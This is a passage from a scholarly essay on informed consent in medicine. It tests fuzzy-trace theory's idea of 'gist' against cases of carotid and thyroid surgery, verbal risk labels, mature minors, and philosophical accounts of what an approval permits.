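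But the ordinal gist cannot replace the categorical one, because Anne has the right ranking too. To exclude both Anne and Carol, a defender of gist must require both gists. The theory offers little reason to do so, because it explains how people choose, and Anne chose well. She compared "no risk" with "some risk" and picked the safer option. Her consent is flawed because she has not accepted a risk she is about to run, and it would be flawed whatever psychologists discovered about decisions.

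Dora is a harder case. She passes both tests even though her numerical error is the largest of the four. She expects the operation to give her a stroke and agrees to it only because she thinks a stroke is otherwise certain. Since 98 patients in 100 come through the operation without a stroke, it would be odd to call her well informed about it.

A defender could also require patients to know whether a risk is low or high. Wilhelms and Reyna count "low", "medium" and "high" risk as ordinal gists, so this requirement is consistent with the theory. It excludes Dora, but it might also exclude Beth, who believes that the operative risk is five times what it is, because a patient could easily call 2% low and 10% high. Yet Beth recalls the figure that Reyna and Hamilton set out to defend. One could separate her from Dora by asking whether the true figures would change either woman's choice, but that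 would no longer be a test of gist.

### Patients who expected the operation to do more harm than good

Carol is invented, but Lloyd and colleagues found similar patients in their 2001 survey. Some were waiting for the operation even though, by their own estimates, it was more likely to cause a stroke than to prevent one and so would leave them worse off.

This comparison is stricter than the one in the table because it allows for strokes that happen after a successful operation. Suppose a patient puts her risk of stroke at 57% without surgery, 30% during surgery, and 45% after a successful operation. Her estimates make surgery the riskier choice, although she seems to rank it as safer because 30% is less than 57%. If 30 patients in 100 have a stroke during surgery and 45% of the other 70 have one later, about 62 have a stroke in all, compared with 57 without surgery. She must combine all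 three estimates correctly to have the right ordinal gist.

Lloyd and his colleagues add that some patients' answers appeared to contradict predictions of fuzzy-trace theory. They probably mean the patients who thought the operation did more harm than good. If people keep the gist when they forget the figures, these patients should still have known that surgery was the safer option.

Reyna could reply that the questionnaire was at fault. A patient who remembers "some risk, but safer than leaving it" has no percentage to report, so she makes one up when she has to put one on a form. There is some evidence for this. Woloshin and colleagues found that women greatly overestimated their risk of breast cancer when asked to state it as a number in 1,000, but were much more accurate when asked whether it was higher than average, lower or about the same.

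The reply is plausible, but if an invented percentage can hide a correct gist, it can also suggest a gist that the patient doesn't have. Someone who wrote 0% may have meant "very unlikely", and someone who wrote 10% may have been guessing. Reyna and Hamilton inferred the gist in those cases from the percentages, so they cannot dismiss percentages in the cases that don't fit their argument. It would have been more useful to ask each patient in words which course she thought more dangerous.

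A doctor also cannot assume that patients given figures for two risks will work out which is greater. Grimes and Snively asked 633 women at a gynaecology clinic to do this, for instance with 1 in 112 and 1 in 384, and overall about 36% could not.

The 2001 study also found that patients who saw more risk in the operation tended to expect more benefit from it, whereas earlier research had found that people who see more risk in something usually see less benefit. The correlation was weak (*r* = 0.29, so one estimate accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other) and only just statistically significant. Both estimates had risen by the day before surgery. Lloyd and his colleagues list cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, among the paper's keywords. A patient who has agreed to something frightening may come to believe that it will do her a great deal of good.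 If so, some of what looks like understanding came after the decision and did not inform it. Another possible explanation is that patients who thought their condition was grave simply gave high numbers to everything.

Patients can also lose the categorical gist, and not only by forgetting a danger. Gattellari and colleagues questioned cancer patients whose doctors had told them that there was no chance of a cure. Of these, 80% said that there was some chance, and 15% put it at 75% or more. They had turned "none" into "some", the reverse of Anne's mistake, so a consistent defender of gist would have to call their consent defective too. Reyna and her colleagues are more lenient towards patients who join clinical trials and speak of benefiting from them, arguing that these patients may hope for a benefit without expecting one. That could excuse a patient who says there is "some chance", but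 hardly one who says 75%. In Gattellari's study, denial predicted the misunderstandings better than anything about how the doctors had communicated, so a clearer explanation might not have helped much.

### Details without the gist

Reyna also holds that patients who know the details still need the gist. For example, the woman who can recite "22.2%" has no idea whether to worry.

*Supporting Health and Medical Decision-Making* gives the example of a drug that reduces pain by 30%, which might take a patient from 7 to 4.9 on a ten-point scale. That drop might make one patient's pain bearable. Another patient might still find the pain unbearable at 4.9, and a third might already have found it bearable at 7. All three could repeat the 30% figure correctly, but none could decide whether the drug was worth taking without knowing which of these cases applied to her.

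An approver can be in the same position. The office manager might open the full list, read and understand all 40 steps, and still not notice that together they permanently shut down the old system.

### Whether minors understand as adults do

In some American states, the mature minor doctrine allows a court to let a minor accept or refuse treatment if she shows the maturity of an adult. Wilhelms and Reyna argue that mature minors should remain an exception, and that nobody should presume that a teenager is one. Their reasons are that informed consent requires understanding the gist, that people rely on gist more as they get older, and that a teenager who handles the details accurately may still miss the gist.

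Their evidence comes mainly from research on risk taking. Adolescents are more likely than adults to reason that the chance of catching HIV from unprotected sex is very small and the benefits of sex are large. Adults may know the same low figure but tend to think that "it only takes once". Reyna, Wilhelms and colleagues (2015), in *Development of Risky Decision Making*, report that reasoning with precise representations promotes risk taking, and that people reason this way less as they mature. Reyna and Mills also tried teaching the gist in an experiment with 734 adolescents in three states. A course that gave the exact probabilities and also stressed the categorical gist did better than a control course on 17 of 26 outcomes, and better on nine than an established course already known to work. This is good evidence that adding the gist to the facts changes what teenagers report doing and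 intending, but it doesn't show that they become better at giving consent.

Reformers have long argued that teenagers reason about medical decisions as well as adults do. In *Evaluating Adolescent Decision Making in Legal Contexts*, Scott, Reppucci and Woolard (1995) trace this claim through the American abortion debate, where advocates said that minors were indistinguishable from adults by mid-adolescence. The early studies behind the claim relied on Jean Piaget's theory that children become able to reason about hypothetical possibilities between about 11 and 14. Psychologists have largely given up the idea that a child reaches a single stage of reasoning that applies to every task. Only a handful of studies had compared minors with adults on legally relevant decisions, and most were small and many used made-up cases in a laboratory. Scott and her colleagues thought that the research generally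 supported the reformers but was weaker than they claimed.

*Adolescents’ cognitive capacity reaches adult levels* provides later and better evidence, from tests of 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. Logical thinking reached adult levels at around 16, but self-restraint in exciting or risky situations did so only after 18. The paper recommends different age limits for different legal purposes, depending on which ability matters more.

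The psychologist Laurence Steinberg applies the earlier limit to medical decisions. In *Does Recent Research on Adolescent Brain Development Inform the Mature Minor Doctrine?* (2013), he argues that people of 15 and over are as mature as adults when they are calm and away from their friends, and that medical decisions usually meet those conditions. By contrast, *The mature minor*, from the same debate, argues that in most people under 21 the brain's control systems do not adequately check its more impulsive ones, and it favours presuming minors to be immature unless someone shows otherwise.

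Steinberg may be too confident that patients are calm. A teenager who has just learned that she has cancer is not in a state of low emotional arousal, even in a quiet consultation. Even among adults in Leicester who had weeks to think, estimates of the danger tripled by the day before surgery. A minor may also agree in order to please her parents, and Scott and her colleagues list parental influence among the things that tests of informed consent overlook.

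Wilhelms and Reyna would not be persuaded even if every consultation were calm. They think the exact, analytic reasoning that earns high scores on tests of logical thinking is immature, so they would not take a high score at 16 as evidence that a teenager understands as an adult does. More data of the same kind would not easily settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what to measure.

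This argument has a problem, though. A teenager who says that a 1-in-1,000 chance of liver failure is worth taking for clear skin has the facts right and has weighed them. Most adults might refuse at once. But if a 45-year-old actuary gave the same answer for the same reasons, nobody would say that she had failed to give informed consent, only that she had an unusual attitude to risk.

Scott and her colleagues separate understanding from attitude to risk. They describe tests of informed consent as assessing understanding and reasoning, but not whether the choice was wise, to protect people's freedom to choose by their own values. They class attitude to risk as "judgment", along with things like attention to the long term. They claim that courts and legislators already use attitude to risk against adolescents, not that the law ought to. On Reyna's theory, attitude to risk depends partly on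 how a person represents the options, so some of what Scott and her colleagues call judgment becomes a matter of understanding. If Reyna is right, a risky choice may be a sign that someone has missed the gist. Applying this principle to consent is dangerous because it lets a doctor treat a patient's disagreement as a failure to understand.

The theory can avoid this because it separates how people understand their options from what they value. A doctor could find out what a teenager thinks liver failure is, and what it would do to her life, without considering which option she prefers. If she can recite "1 in 1,000" but doesn't know that she might need a transplant, she has the details without the gist. If she understands all that and still wants the drug, the remaining difference is one of values. The HIV research mostly shows that adolescents weigh small risks differently from adults, which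 does not by itself show that they fail to understand those risks.

Exact reasoning would even help with the carotid patient's decision. A 16-year-old who remembered both figures and noticed that 2 is much less than 22 would have both the categorical and the ordinal gist, and would be better informed than nearly everyone in the Leicester survey.

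## How much detail a gist must keep

The carotid patients had all heard the figures, though most later forgot them. Other patients hear only a rough description because someone else has decided how much detail they need. *Discounting a Surgical Risk* (Schwartz, 2012) discusses a fictional example. Ms Reid, a teacher, has a lump in her thyroid. A biopsy was inconclusive, and Dr Feng recommends surgery rather than a second biopsy. Dr Feng says the main complications are bleeding and infection. She adds that there is a slight risk of injuring a nerve to the vocal cords, but that she has done the operation many times and the injury is "very rare". Ms Reid agrees at once. A few days after the operation she comes back, barely audible, with a journal article that puts the risk at 4%. She says she would never have had the surgery if she had known.

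Dr Feng had told Ms Reid that the operation carried some risk to her voice, so she had the categorical gist, at least nominally. If that were enough, she would have no complaint. One weakness of her complaint is that she makes it after losing her voice, when almost any risk would look too high. The case also leaves open whether her voice will recover, which would matter to the decision as much as the percentage.

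### What people take "rare" to mean

The European Union's guidelines on describing side effects define "rare" as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so a "very rare" injury should be rarer still. The guidelines call risks of 1–10% "common", as Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) note in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*. By that standard, Dr Feng was badly wrong to call a 4% risk "very rare".

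Patients don't use words like "common" and "rare" as the guidelines do. Berry, Knapp and Raynor (2003), in *Communicating risk of medication side effects*, told members of the public about an imaginary prescription and asked how likely its side effects were. Schwartz reports that the guesses for "rare" ran from 0% to 70%, with about half between 5% and 20%. In the experiment that used the words "common" and "rare", only 7 of 180 participants gave a figure inside the official range.

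Many people who hear "rare" therefore imagine a risk higher than 4%. A patient who did so and agreed to the surgery would have accepted more danger than she faced. Ms Reid seems to have imagined a much lower risk, and Dr Feng had no way of telling which kind of patient she was talking to.

The official word, "common", would hardly have helped Ms Reid more. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on medicine leaflets, including one with 120 patients who took statins to lower their cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" put the risk at 34.2% on average, against 8.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. If Dr Feng had said "common", Ms Reid might have refused because she thought that one patient in three loses her voice. Patients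 who saw the number for "rare" also overestimated the risk. The guidelines define "rare" as at most 0.1%, so an average estimate of 2.1% is at least 21 times the actual risk.

### The dispute over mandatory numbers

Because people interpret such words so differently, many experts think doctors should always give patients the numbers. Schwartz (2011), in *Questioning the Quantitative Imperative*, calls this view the quantitative imperative and argues against it. The view is especially influential among designers of decision aids, the pamphlets, videos and programs that explain a patient's options. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, the field's main guidelines, recommend giving the chance of every good and bad outcome, with and without the treatment.

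His own example, of 1,300 women aged 40 with an average risk of breast cancer, shows why the view is attractive. According to a 2009 model, about 42 will die of the disease if they all have a mammogram every two years from age 50 to 69, and 41 if they start at 40. The extra ten years of screening also lead to about 600 false positives and 50 unnecessary biopsies. A woman who hears only that earlier screening "slightly" lowers her risk and has "some" chance of a false alarm can't weigh one against the other.

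Schwartz also supplies an argument that supporters of the view had not spelled out. Under expected utility theory, an option's value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so nobody can calculate it without the probabilities. On this argument, if some patients can't do the calculation even with the probabilities, they need to be taught how.

He replies that many patients cannot use the numbers. In American surveys, at least 22% of adults could do little more with numbers than count, and another 33% could manage only simple tasks such as basic arithmetic. Even in a well-educated group, 16–20% failed the easiest questions, such as which of 1%, 5% or 10% is the largest risk. Patients at a general clinic had to pick the better of two preventive treatments. Only 42% succeeded when shown how many percentage points each treatment took off the risk,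 and 30% when shown how many people would need treating for one to benefit.

When told that 10 people in 100 will get a disease, many people who are good with numbers still mistakenly feel sure that they will be among the other 90. *Beyond Fracture Probability* describes patients who see the number for their risk of breaking a bone but miss its gist, taking a high score, such as 20% or more, to be low or intermediate.

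Schwartz applies this to the reasonable person standard of disclosure. He argues that if the reasonable person is about as good with numbers as the average person, she may not find percentages significant. This doesn't follow, because people can want information that they need help to interpret. Patients do generally report wanting numbers, according to *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021).

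Later evidence also counts against his view that numbers confuse the people who are worst at arithmetic. In *Numbers Matter to Informed Patient Choices*, Peters, Hart and colleagues (2014) described the side effects of an imaginary cholesterol drug to 905 Americans, with or without numbers. Among the less numerate, 69% overestimated the risks without numbers and 18% did with them. Among the more numerate, the shares were 66% and 6%. The numbers helped the less numerate a great deal, though slightly less than they helped the more numerate.

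Schwartz had already answered results like these in 2011, when he noted that no study had shown that patients who score better on such tests make better decisions. That evidence is still largely missing. Bonner and colleagues agree that patients understand risks more accurately from numbers than from words, but think it less clear that numbers must come first. In three studies of cancer screening, giving numbers raised uptake in one, made no difference in another and lowered people's intentions to attend in the third. Nobody can tell which result was an improvement without knowing what those patients wanted.

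He argues more convincingly that the 4% means little to Ms Reid unless she also knows how likely the lump is to be cancer, which he puts at 5–10% for a biopsy result like hers. She would also need to know how often a second biopsy gives a clear result and how often it misses a cancer, and Dr Feng may not have good figures for either. Giving her only the 4% could frighten her out of an operation she needs.

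The two sides differ little in practice. Schwartz thinks patients who want the data should always be able to get it, and doctors should press it on them harder when a procedure is risky or its benefits are uncertain. Most decision aids already give numbers. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* found them in 160 of 198 aids, though 49 had at least one section that described risks only in words. On the evidence from Peters and colleagues, Dr Feng should have given the 4% figure, but she would still have had to explain what it meant for someone who teaches for a living.

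### Coherence, correspondence and omission

Reyna sets standards for a good gist, so fuzzy-trace theory does not excuse vagueness, though people sometimes think it does. A gist must be coherent, meaning that its parts fit together and make sense of the situation. It must also correspond to reality and include every crucial feature.

Her example of a wrong gist is the idea that people catch sexually transmitted disease through an "exchange of bodily fluids". This idea is coherent, explains why condoms work, and is roughly right for HIV. But herpes and the human papillomavirus can pass from skin to skin, including skin that a condom doesn't cover. Someone who reasons well from this gist will conclude that a condom protects fully against both, and will have less reason to check the gist because it seems sensible.

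Ms Reid's gist was coherent as well. She thought she had a worrying lump, a routine operation would remove it, and the one nasty complication almost never happened. Whether a 4% risk is "very rare" depends on whose usage counts, but it is easier to see what her gist left out. Schwartz thinks she mainly missed that she faced a difficult choice, with real advantages to waiting and having another biopsy.

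The third standard depends heavily on what counts as "crucial". Risk to the voice is crucial for a teacher and less so for someone who works in silence. Reyna says that good decisions connect the gist of the options to a person's core values, which suggests that nobody can tell what is crucial without considering those values.

### The same-choice test

The following test, which neither Reyna nor Schwartz proposes, makes "crucial" more exact. A gist leaves open a range of possible situations. *It suffices for a choice if this person, with her values, would choose the same option whichever of them she knew she was in.* The details it omits then could not have changed her mind.

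Suppose, for example, that having the operation now, rather than another biopsy, is worth 1 point to Ms Reid before she counts the risk to her voice, and that losing her voice would subtract 100 points. If the risk of losing it is *p*, the operation is better for her when 1 − 100*p* is greater than zero. That means the operation is better when *p* is below 1%, and another biopsy is better when *p* is above 1%.

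| What she understands | Risks this allows | Her choice | Does it suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is some risk to my voice" | Anything above 0% | Surgery below 1%, biopsy above | No |
| "It's rare", as the public reads the word | 0% to 70% | Surgery below 1%, biopsy above | No |
| "It's rare", as the EU defines the word | 0.01% to 0.1% | Surgery | Yes, but it is false |
| "It happens to more than 1 patient in 100" | Above 1% | Biopsy | Yes |
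| "The risk is 4%" | 4% | Biopsy | Yes |

The official sense of "rare" passes the test but would still have misled her, because the true risk is outside the range it covers. The test therefore works only when combined with Reyna's requirement that a gist correspond to reality.

The last two rows give Ms Reid the same guidance. With these values she doesn't need the figure of 4%, since "more than 1 in 100" is enough for her to decide. Another patient might lose only 10 points if she lost her voice, so her choice would change at a risk of 10%. "Fewer than 10 in 100" would be enough for her, and she would rightly choose the operation that Ms Reid should have refused.

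The test can also show when a second number is unnecessary. Suppose the benefit of operating now is worth 1 point if the chance of cancer is 5% and 2 points if it is 10%. Ms Reid would then switch from operating now to the biopsy at a risk to her voice somewhere between 1% and 2%. Since the actual risk is 4%, she would choose the biopsy either way, and Dr Feng could leave the chance of cancer vague. If the risk to her voice were 1.5%, her choice would depend on whether the chance of cancer was 5% or 10%. So whether a patient needs one detail depends partly on the others.

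Ms Reid couldn't have run this test herself, because she would have needed the details that her gist left out. Dr Feng could have come close. She knew that Ms Reid worked at a school, having advised her to book the operation before a long weekend there, so she could have asked whether Ms Reid would still want the surgery if one patient in a hundred lost her voice.

Details may also change how a risk feels without changing the decision. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, about 280 women considered a hypothetical choice about treatment after breast cancer. Those who saw no probabilities rated the risk of hormone treatment higher than those who saw the probabilities as a picture (7.34 against 6.44). The format had no significant effect on what the women said they would choose. This fits the idea that many of them didn't need the numbers to decide,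 but the average result could hide individual women who would have chosen differently with them.

When a choice is close, a gist is rarely enough. Starting mammograms at 40 leads to about 600 false positives for each breast cancer death it prevents. A woman who would accept 10,000 false positives to prevent one death needs to know only that early screening saves a few lives and produces many false positives. If her limit is nearer 500, she needs the figures. Even the figures may not be enough to decide, because they come from one of six models, and that model found less benefit than the others.

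The test also requires that a person would make one definite choice in each situation. The framing experiments show that people sometimes choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. When that happens, *c*(*s*) has no single value, so the test gives no result.

### When the choice would have been the same

A carotid patient who has a 22% risk of stroke without surgery should choose surgery whether she believes the operative risk is 0%, 2% or 10%. If she believes it is 10%, this holds only if the risk remaining after a successful operation is less than about 13%.

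As Carol's case suggested, the bare gist of "some risk" fails the test here, while the ordinal gist passes.

The patient who recalls the risk as 0% would have signed even if someone had corrected her just before. The reason her approval counts as uninformed must therefore be that she never accepted the risk, which was also the reason in Anne's case.

The difference between a 0% and a 2% risk of stroke can matter even to a patient who would have signed either way, partly because surgery is seldom the only thing she has to decide. If she knew about the risk, she might make a will first, or tell her sister where the spare keys are. The risk can also affect timing. A patient whose daughter is getting married next month might have the operation now if it were perfectly safe, but wait until after the wedding if the risk were 2%, so believing in 0% does change her choice. A third patient might have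 no such plans and do nothing differently. She would still have grounds for complaint, so consent must require something that the same-choice test leaves out.

This further requirement needs a limit, or patients would have to know about every remote danger. Edelson and Reyna (2023), in *Providing the Gist of Medical Expertise in the Context of Laws*, describe the risks of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as "nil". The vaccine does have a serious but usually treatable risk of about 1 in a million. A parent who remembers that risk as zero has the gist that Edelson and Reyna recommend, unlike the surgical patient who remembers 2% as zero. Each would have made the same choice if they had known the true figure.

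Only the size and seriousness of the risk can separate the two cases. A 2% risk is 20,000 in a million, and a stroke often can't be treated the way an allergic reaction can. Someone still has to judge which risks are too small to count, and the same-choice test can't help with that because neither person's choice would have changed.

### True summaries that steer

A summary can be true and still push a patient towards one option. Dr Feng might have said that most patients' voices are fine afterwards and that the operation would show for certain whether the lump was cancer. This would have been accurate, since 96 patients in 100 keep their voices, and Ms Reid would probably have agreed just as quickly. Schwartz says that in the story itself, Dr Feng slipped a recommendation into her account of the risks. A doctor who supplies the gist has plenty of opportunity to do this, perhaps without noticing.

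The same-choice test gives some protection. "Most patients are fine" allows any risk up to nearly 50%, so it fails the test for Ms Reid even though it is true. The test doesn't help when the facts are complete but the wording is slanted, and a bare number can be slanted too. Schwartz suggests that Dr Feng could have made Ms Reid take the danger seriously by saying that 4% of patients suffer the injury and leaving out the 96% who don't, because he worries that people who hear both figures will dwell on the comforting one. He may be right, but giving her only the worrying figure also steers her.

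Edelson and Reyna reply that a deliberately balanced account can mislead more than a frank gist. They describe a nine-page decision aid about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Its list of disadvantages has separate entries for the 1-in-a-million risk of a serious complication and the guilt a parent might then feel. Its charts show the number of children who fall ill with each disease next to the number who have side effects from the vaccine, including minor ones such as a sore arm. A parent could easily conclude that the two dangers are comparable, whereas a fair summary of unequal options would make the inequality clear.

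This is convincing for the vaccine but less reassuring in Ms Reid's case, because Dr Feng evidently thought her options were lopsided too. Edelson and Reyna say that when the options are closer, the gist should convey that they compete and that the outcome is uncertain. Somebody still has to decide whether the options are close or lopsided. Edelson and Reyna propose drawing the gist from patients and clinicians with long experience of the decision, which is better than relying on one surgeon. This would work less well where the experienced patients disagree, as teachers and people who work in silence probably would about this operation.

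Their remedy is to give patients the gist "along with easy access to the details". Schwartz starts from the opposite position and reaches nearly the same conclusion. Access to details is not enough on its own. American rules now push hospitals to release test results to patients immediately, so a patient may open hers on a Friday evening, see several values marked "high" or "low", and have nobody to ask until Monday. After the rules came in, patients at one hospital centre looked at about 30% more of their results before talking to a clinician, and the number of messages they sent within hours of looking nearly doubled.

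Giving a gist and making the details available avoids that problem, but people have to know when the details are worth looking at. Dr Feng asked Ms Reid what questions she had, but Ms Reid didn't ask about the risk because "very rare" gave her no reason to. She later found the figure of 4% for herself in a journal article. Dr Feng could have said that there was a small chance of lasting damage to Ms Reid's voice and that some teachers would turn the operation down because of it, and offered to give her the figure. Ms Reid would then have had a reason to ask for the detail her choice depended on.

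The wording of the gist can also affect how patients read the details. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which 339 people read about the side effects of paclitaxel, a cancer drug. Some saw only a numerical range for each side effect, while others saw the same range with a word such as "common". People who saw the word gave higher estimates for every side effect, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them.

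## What an approval given on a summary permits

A patient who agrees to an operation gives the surgeon permission to do something that would otherwise be an assault. Philosophers call consent valid when it releases someone from a duty, such as the surgeon's duty not to cut the patient open. So we can ask which acts a patient permits when she understands only the gist, as well as whether she knows enough to choose well.

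Three patients help compare the answers. Anne, who recalled the risk of carotid surgery as 0%, knows that the surgeon will open her neck and clear an artery but thinks nothing can go wrong. Ellen knows that her operation carries a 2% risk of death but thinks the surgeon will remove her gall bladder, when he plans to remove part of her liver. Fay stops her surgeon as he starts to explain and says she trusts him and would rather not hear the details.

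Anne misses the gist of the consequences, and Ellen misses the gist of the act. Reyna's medical examples are mostly about consequences, such as the chance of a stroke. Ellen's consent looks worse than Anne's, but Ellen would pass any test that asked only whether she knew about the risk.

### Consent to an act under a description

O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, argues that people consent in the first instance to a proposition describing an act, not to the act itself. A patient can consent to one description without consenting to another that it implies, if she doesn't see the connection. The same holds for effects. If she agrees to a treatment without knowing that it causes nausea, she has not agreed to the nausea, even if every doctor knows about it.

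O'Neill's example is Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool, where some parents had consented to the removal of tissue from their dead children and later objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic, even though organs consist of tissue. Agreeing to "remove the lump" works the same way. Suppose the surgeon can remove Ms Reid's lump only by taking out half of her thyroid gland. If she doesn't know this, agreeing to lose the lump doesn't mean she has agreed to lose half the gland.

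If people approve an act only under the description they were given, nearly all consent is in doubt. Removing a lump also involves clamping blood vessels, and few patients have agreed to that under that description. O'Neill acknowledges that anyone can expand a description endlessly, so completely specific consent is an illusion, and that a form asking patients to approve dozens of separate propositions encourages them to tick boxes. She proposes letting patients ask for as much further detail as they like, which is sensible but doesn't settle what a patient who never asked has permitted.

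Millum and Bromwich (2018) propose in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that an approval covers what the two people have successfully communicated to each other, including what they left unsaid because the context made it obvious. In Millum and Bromwich's later paper, Shannon asks Yusef if she may kiss him, and he agrees. He has permitted a kiss on the mouth or cheek, more or less now, but not a kiss tomorrow or a haircut. Likewise, a patient who lets a nurse draw some blood has permitted her to put a thin needle in one arm and take a small amount, so she could not defend taking two pints by saying that he had agreed.

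This rule supports O'Neill's verdict on Alder Hey for a different reason. If the hospital meant whole organs and the parents pictured slivers on a slide, the slivers were all that both sides understood the approval to cover. The rule also suggests how to read a summary. The office manager's yes to "move the supplier records" covers copying files but not writing to the suppliers. Whether it covers deleting the old copies depends on what people in her position would ordinarily take "move" to mean, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

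Ellen and her surgeon share little understanding of the operation beyond the fact that it will be on her abdomen, so he does not have her permission to cut her liver. If nothing she said revealed her mistake, Millum and Bromwich would accept that he may have acted permissibly, but he would still have been innocently mistaken in thinking he had her consent.

A false belief like Ellen's does not by itself spoil consent, though. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) describes a patient whose nurse tells him that the doctor will put a tube down his throat to take cells from his stomach. He insists that the tube is for taking photographs, as it was last time, but says he is happy with either. He is wrong about what will happen, but he has consented to the biopsy because he could conceive of it and said yes to it. Ellen could have permitted the liver operation in the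 same way, by telling her surgeon to remove whichever of the two organs needed removing.

### How much a patient must know about the consequences

Anne's surgeon does not intend to cause a stroke, so Anne can know which act she is permitting and still be wrong about its possible consequences. Dougherty also discusses a case in which the line between act and consequence is less clear. A patient signs for the removal of his prostate without knowing that it will make him sterile, which he is unwilling to accept. One could treat sterility as an effect of the operation or describe the operation itself as a sterilisation. Even in Anne's clearer case, philosophers would disagree about whether her consent is valid.

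Beauchamp and Faden would say it is not. As Dougherty reads them, they require substantial understanding of the act's nature and purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, and a 2% risk of stroke is surely material.

Their reason is that without this understanding Anne cannot authorise the operation autonomously. O'Neill doubts that informed consent should rest so heavily on autonomy. Writers have used the word for everything from liberty to self-knowledge, and consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices just as much as independent ones. She thinks the point of consent is to assure us that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Nobody deceived Anne, who forgot or misheard. On this view her consent to the operation seems genuine, although it doesn't cover a risk she has never considered. O'Neill may have become more demanding later. *Rethinking informed consent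 in bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) treats consent as a communicative transaction, and Dougherty takes this to mean that a patient must understand everything the doctor is required to disclose.

Some writers on research ethics propose a lower standard based on the volunteer's interests. According to Millum and Bromwich, David Wendler and Christine Grady appear to hold that a volunteer must understand the facts relevant to her interests, which need not include everything that researchers tell her. Wendler argues that researchers must disclose that chance will decide which treatment each volunteer gets, but that volunteers need not understand this. This standard reduces what a volunteer must understand, but it doesn't help Anne, because a stroke is relevant to anybody's interests.

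Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, first published in 2003, goes further. He accuses the usual view of mistaking an aspiration for a minimum standard. Since so many volunteers misunderstand their trials, enforcing the standard would put a stop to many studies that are otherwise perfectly ethical. As Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, reconstructs it, his argument has three steps:

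1. A volunteer needs to understand the balance of risk and benefit so that she can protect her interests.
2. In some trials, reviewers have independently confirmed that the likely benefit to the volunteer herself outweighs the risk, so her clinical interests are already safe.
3. She can therefore give valid consent to such a trial without understanding that balance, provided she knows what it means to consent and has a basic description of what will happen to her, such as injections.

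Bromwich replies that hardly any trials fit the second step. Even a trial that compares two standard treatments usually adds blood tests, scans or lumbar punctures to collect data, and these carry risks without helping the patient. In the few trials that fit, volunteers who think their care is designed for their own good are correct, so they have no misconception to excuse.

This is a good objection in research but a weak one in ordinary treatment, which adds no procedures to collect data. Carotid surgery was in Anne's clinical interest whether or not she knew the risk, so Sreenivasan's reasoning ought to work for her if it works anywhere. The problem in her case is that patients also have interests that aren't clinical. No reviewer could know that she wanted to see her daughter married before taking a 2% risk of a stroke.

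Sreenivasan also asks why ignorant consent to a favourable trial should count for less than an ignorant refusal, which everybody respects. Bromwich's answer seems right. Someone who refuses out of ignorance may lose a benefit, but leaving her alone doesn't violate her rights, whereas cutting into her body requires her permission.

Bromwich and Millum think a person can give permission without knowing the risks. They argue that we can make sense of agreeing to an act without knowing its risks or purpose, but not without knowing what the act is. A patient who mishears a request to take blood as a question about the traffic, and says yes, has consented to nothing. But I can lend you my car for an hour without knowing why you want it, and their volunteer could agree to take a drug with undiscovered risks.

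Anne's case differs from both examples because she believes that her operation is safe. The car's owner has a fair idea of what can happen to a car in an hour. The volunteer has heard that the drug may have unknown risks, so he has at least the categorical gist that it might harm him. So a person can consent without knowing the particular risks, but perhaps not while believing that there are none.

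Dougherty requires some grasp of the consequences and supports this requirement with a case in which nobody is at fault. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter. A medic can pull him out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysing him, or wait for engineers who could free him safely, but with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses and kills him first. She could also prop up the structure with a beam, which would crush his foot. The two share no language. She mimes moving him, and he gives a thumbs-up.

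The refugee knows what act he is permitting, and the medic has done everything she can to inform him. But Dougherty holds that his thumbs-up cannot justify moving him, because he knows nothing of the paralysis or the alternatives. She has to decide based on what is best for him, as she would if he were unconscious. A thumbs-down might still be a reason not to move him, since refusing requires less understanding than consenting.

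This is persuasive but not decisive. Millum and Bromwich hold that researchers and clinicians owe duties of care besides getting valid consent. They could say that the refugee did consent to the move and that the medic must also consider his interests because so much is at stake. She should do the same thing on both accounts. The accounts differ on whether moving him would violate his rights if she had judged his interests badly, and intuitions about that are much less firm.

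Dougherty's case also suggests how detailed a patient's understanding of the consequences should be. He proposes imagining that nobody can tell her anything and asking which gaps in her knowledge would still invalidate her consent. He expects the list to be short, covering major risks and benefits and the existence of alternatives. He also allows that a patient who cannot grasp what a side effect is may still know roughly how likely and how bad it is, and that this could be enough for her to take responsibility for the rest. That is close to gist in Reyna's sense, but more specific than "some risk" because it includes a rough size. Anne lacks this understanding, but a patient who put the risk at 10% would probably have enough, since she overestimates the danger and accepts it anyway.

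### Declining the details

Fay lacks understanding by choice, not through confusion, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that consent requires understanding. Dougherty notes that Faden and Beauchamp's own history of informed consent describes a waiver, by which a patient gives up her claim to be informed, as an exception to the rule. But if understanding is what makes an authorisation autonomous, it is hard to see why Fay's should count, and if hers does count, understanding cannot be essential. Sreenivasan named the problem in the title of a 2016 lecture, "Waiver or Understanding? A Dilemma for Autonomists about Informed Consent".

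A defender of autonomy could answer that Fay understands she is leaving the decision to her surgeon, and that people often delegate sensibly. But she still needs the gist of the decision she is handing over. It matters whether she thinks her surgeon is choosing stitches or making a choice that could leave her unable to speak.

O'Neill takes a simpler view of patients like Fay. A patient who can get more information whenever she wants it, but decides without it, has judged that she knows enough, and nobody has deceived her. O'Neill pairs this control over information with a right to withdraw consent later. The pairing works well for chemotherapy or a long trial, which a patient can stop halfway, but less well for surgery, since, as O'Neill concedes, a removed appendix can't be put back. Fay has only the control over information, which helps her only if, unlike Ms Reid, she has some idea of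 what she is declining to hear.

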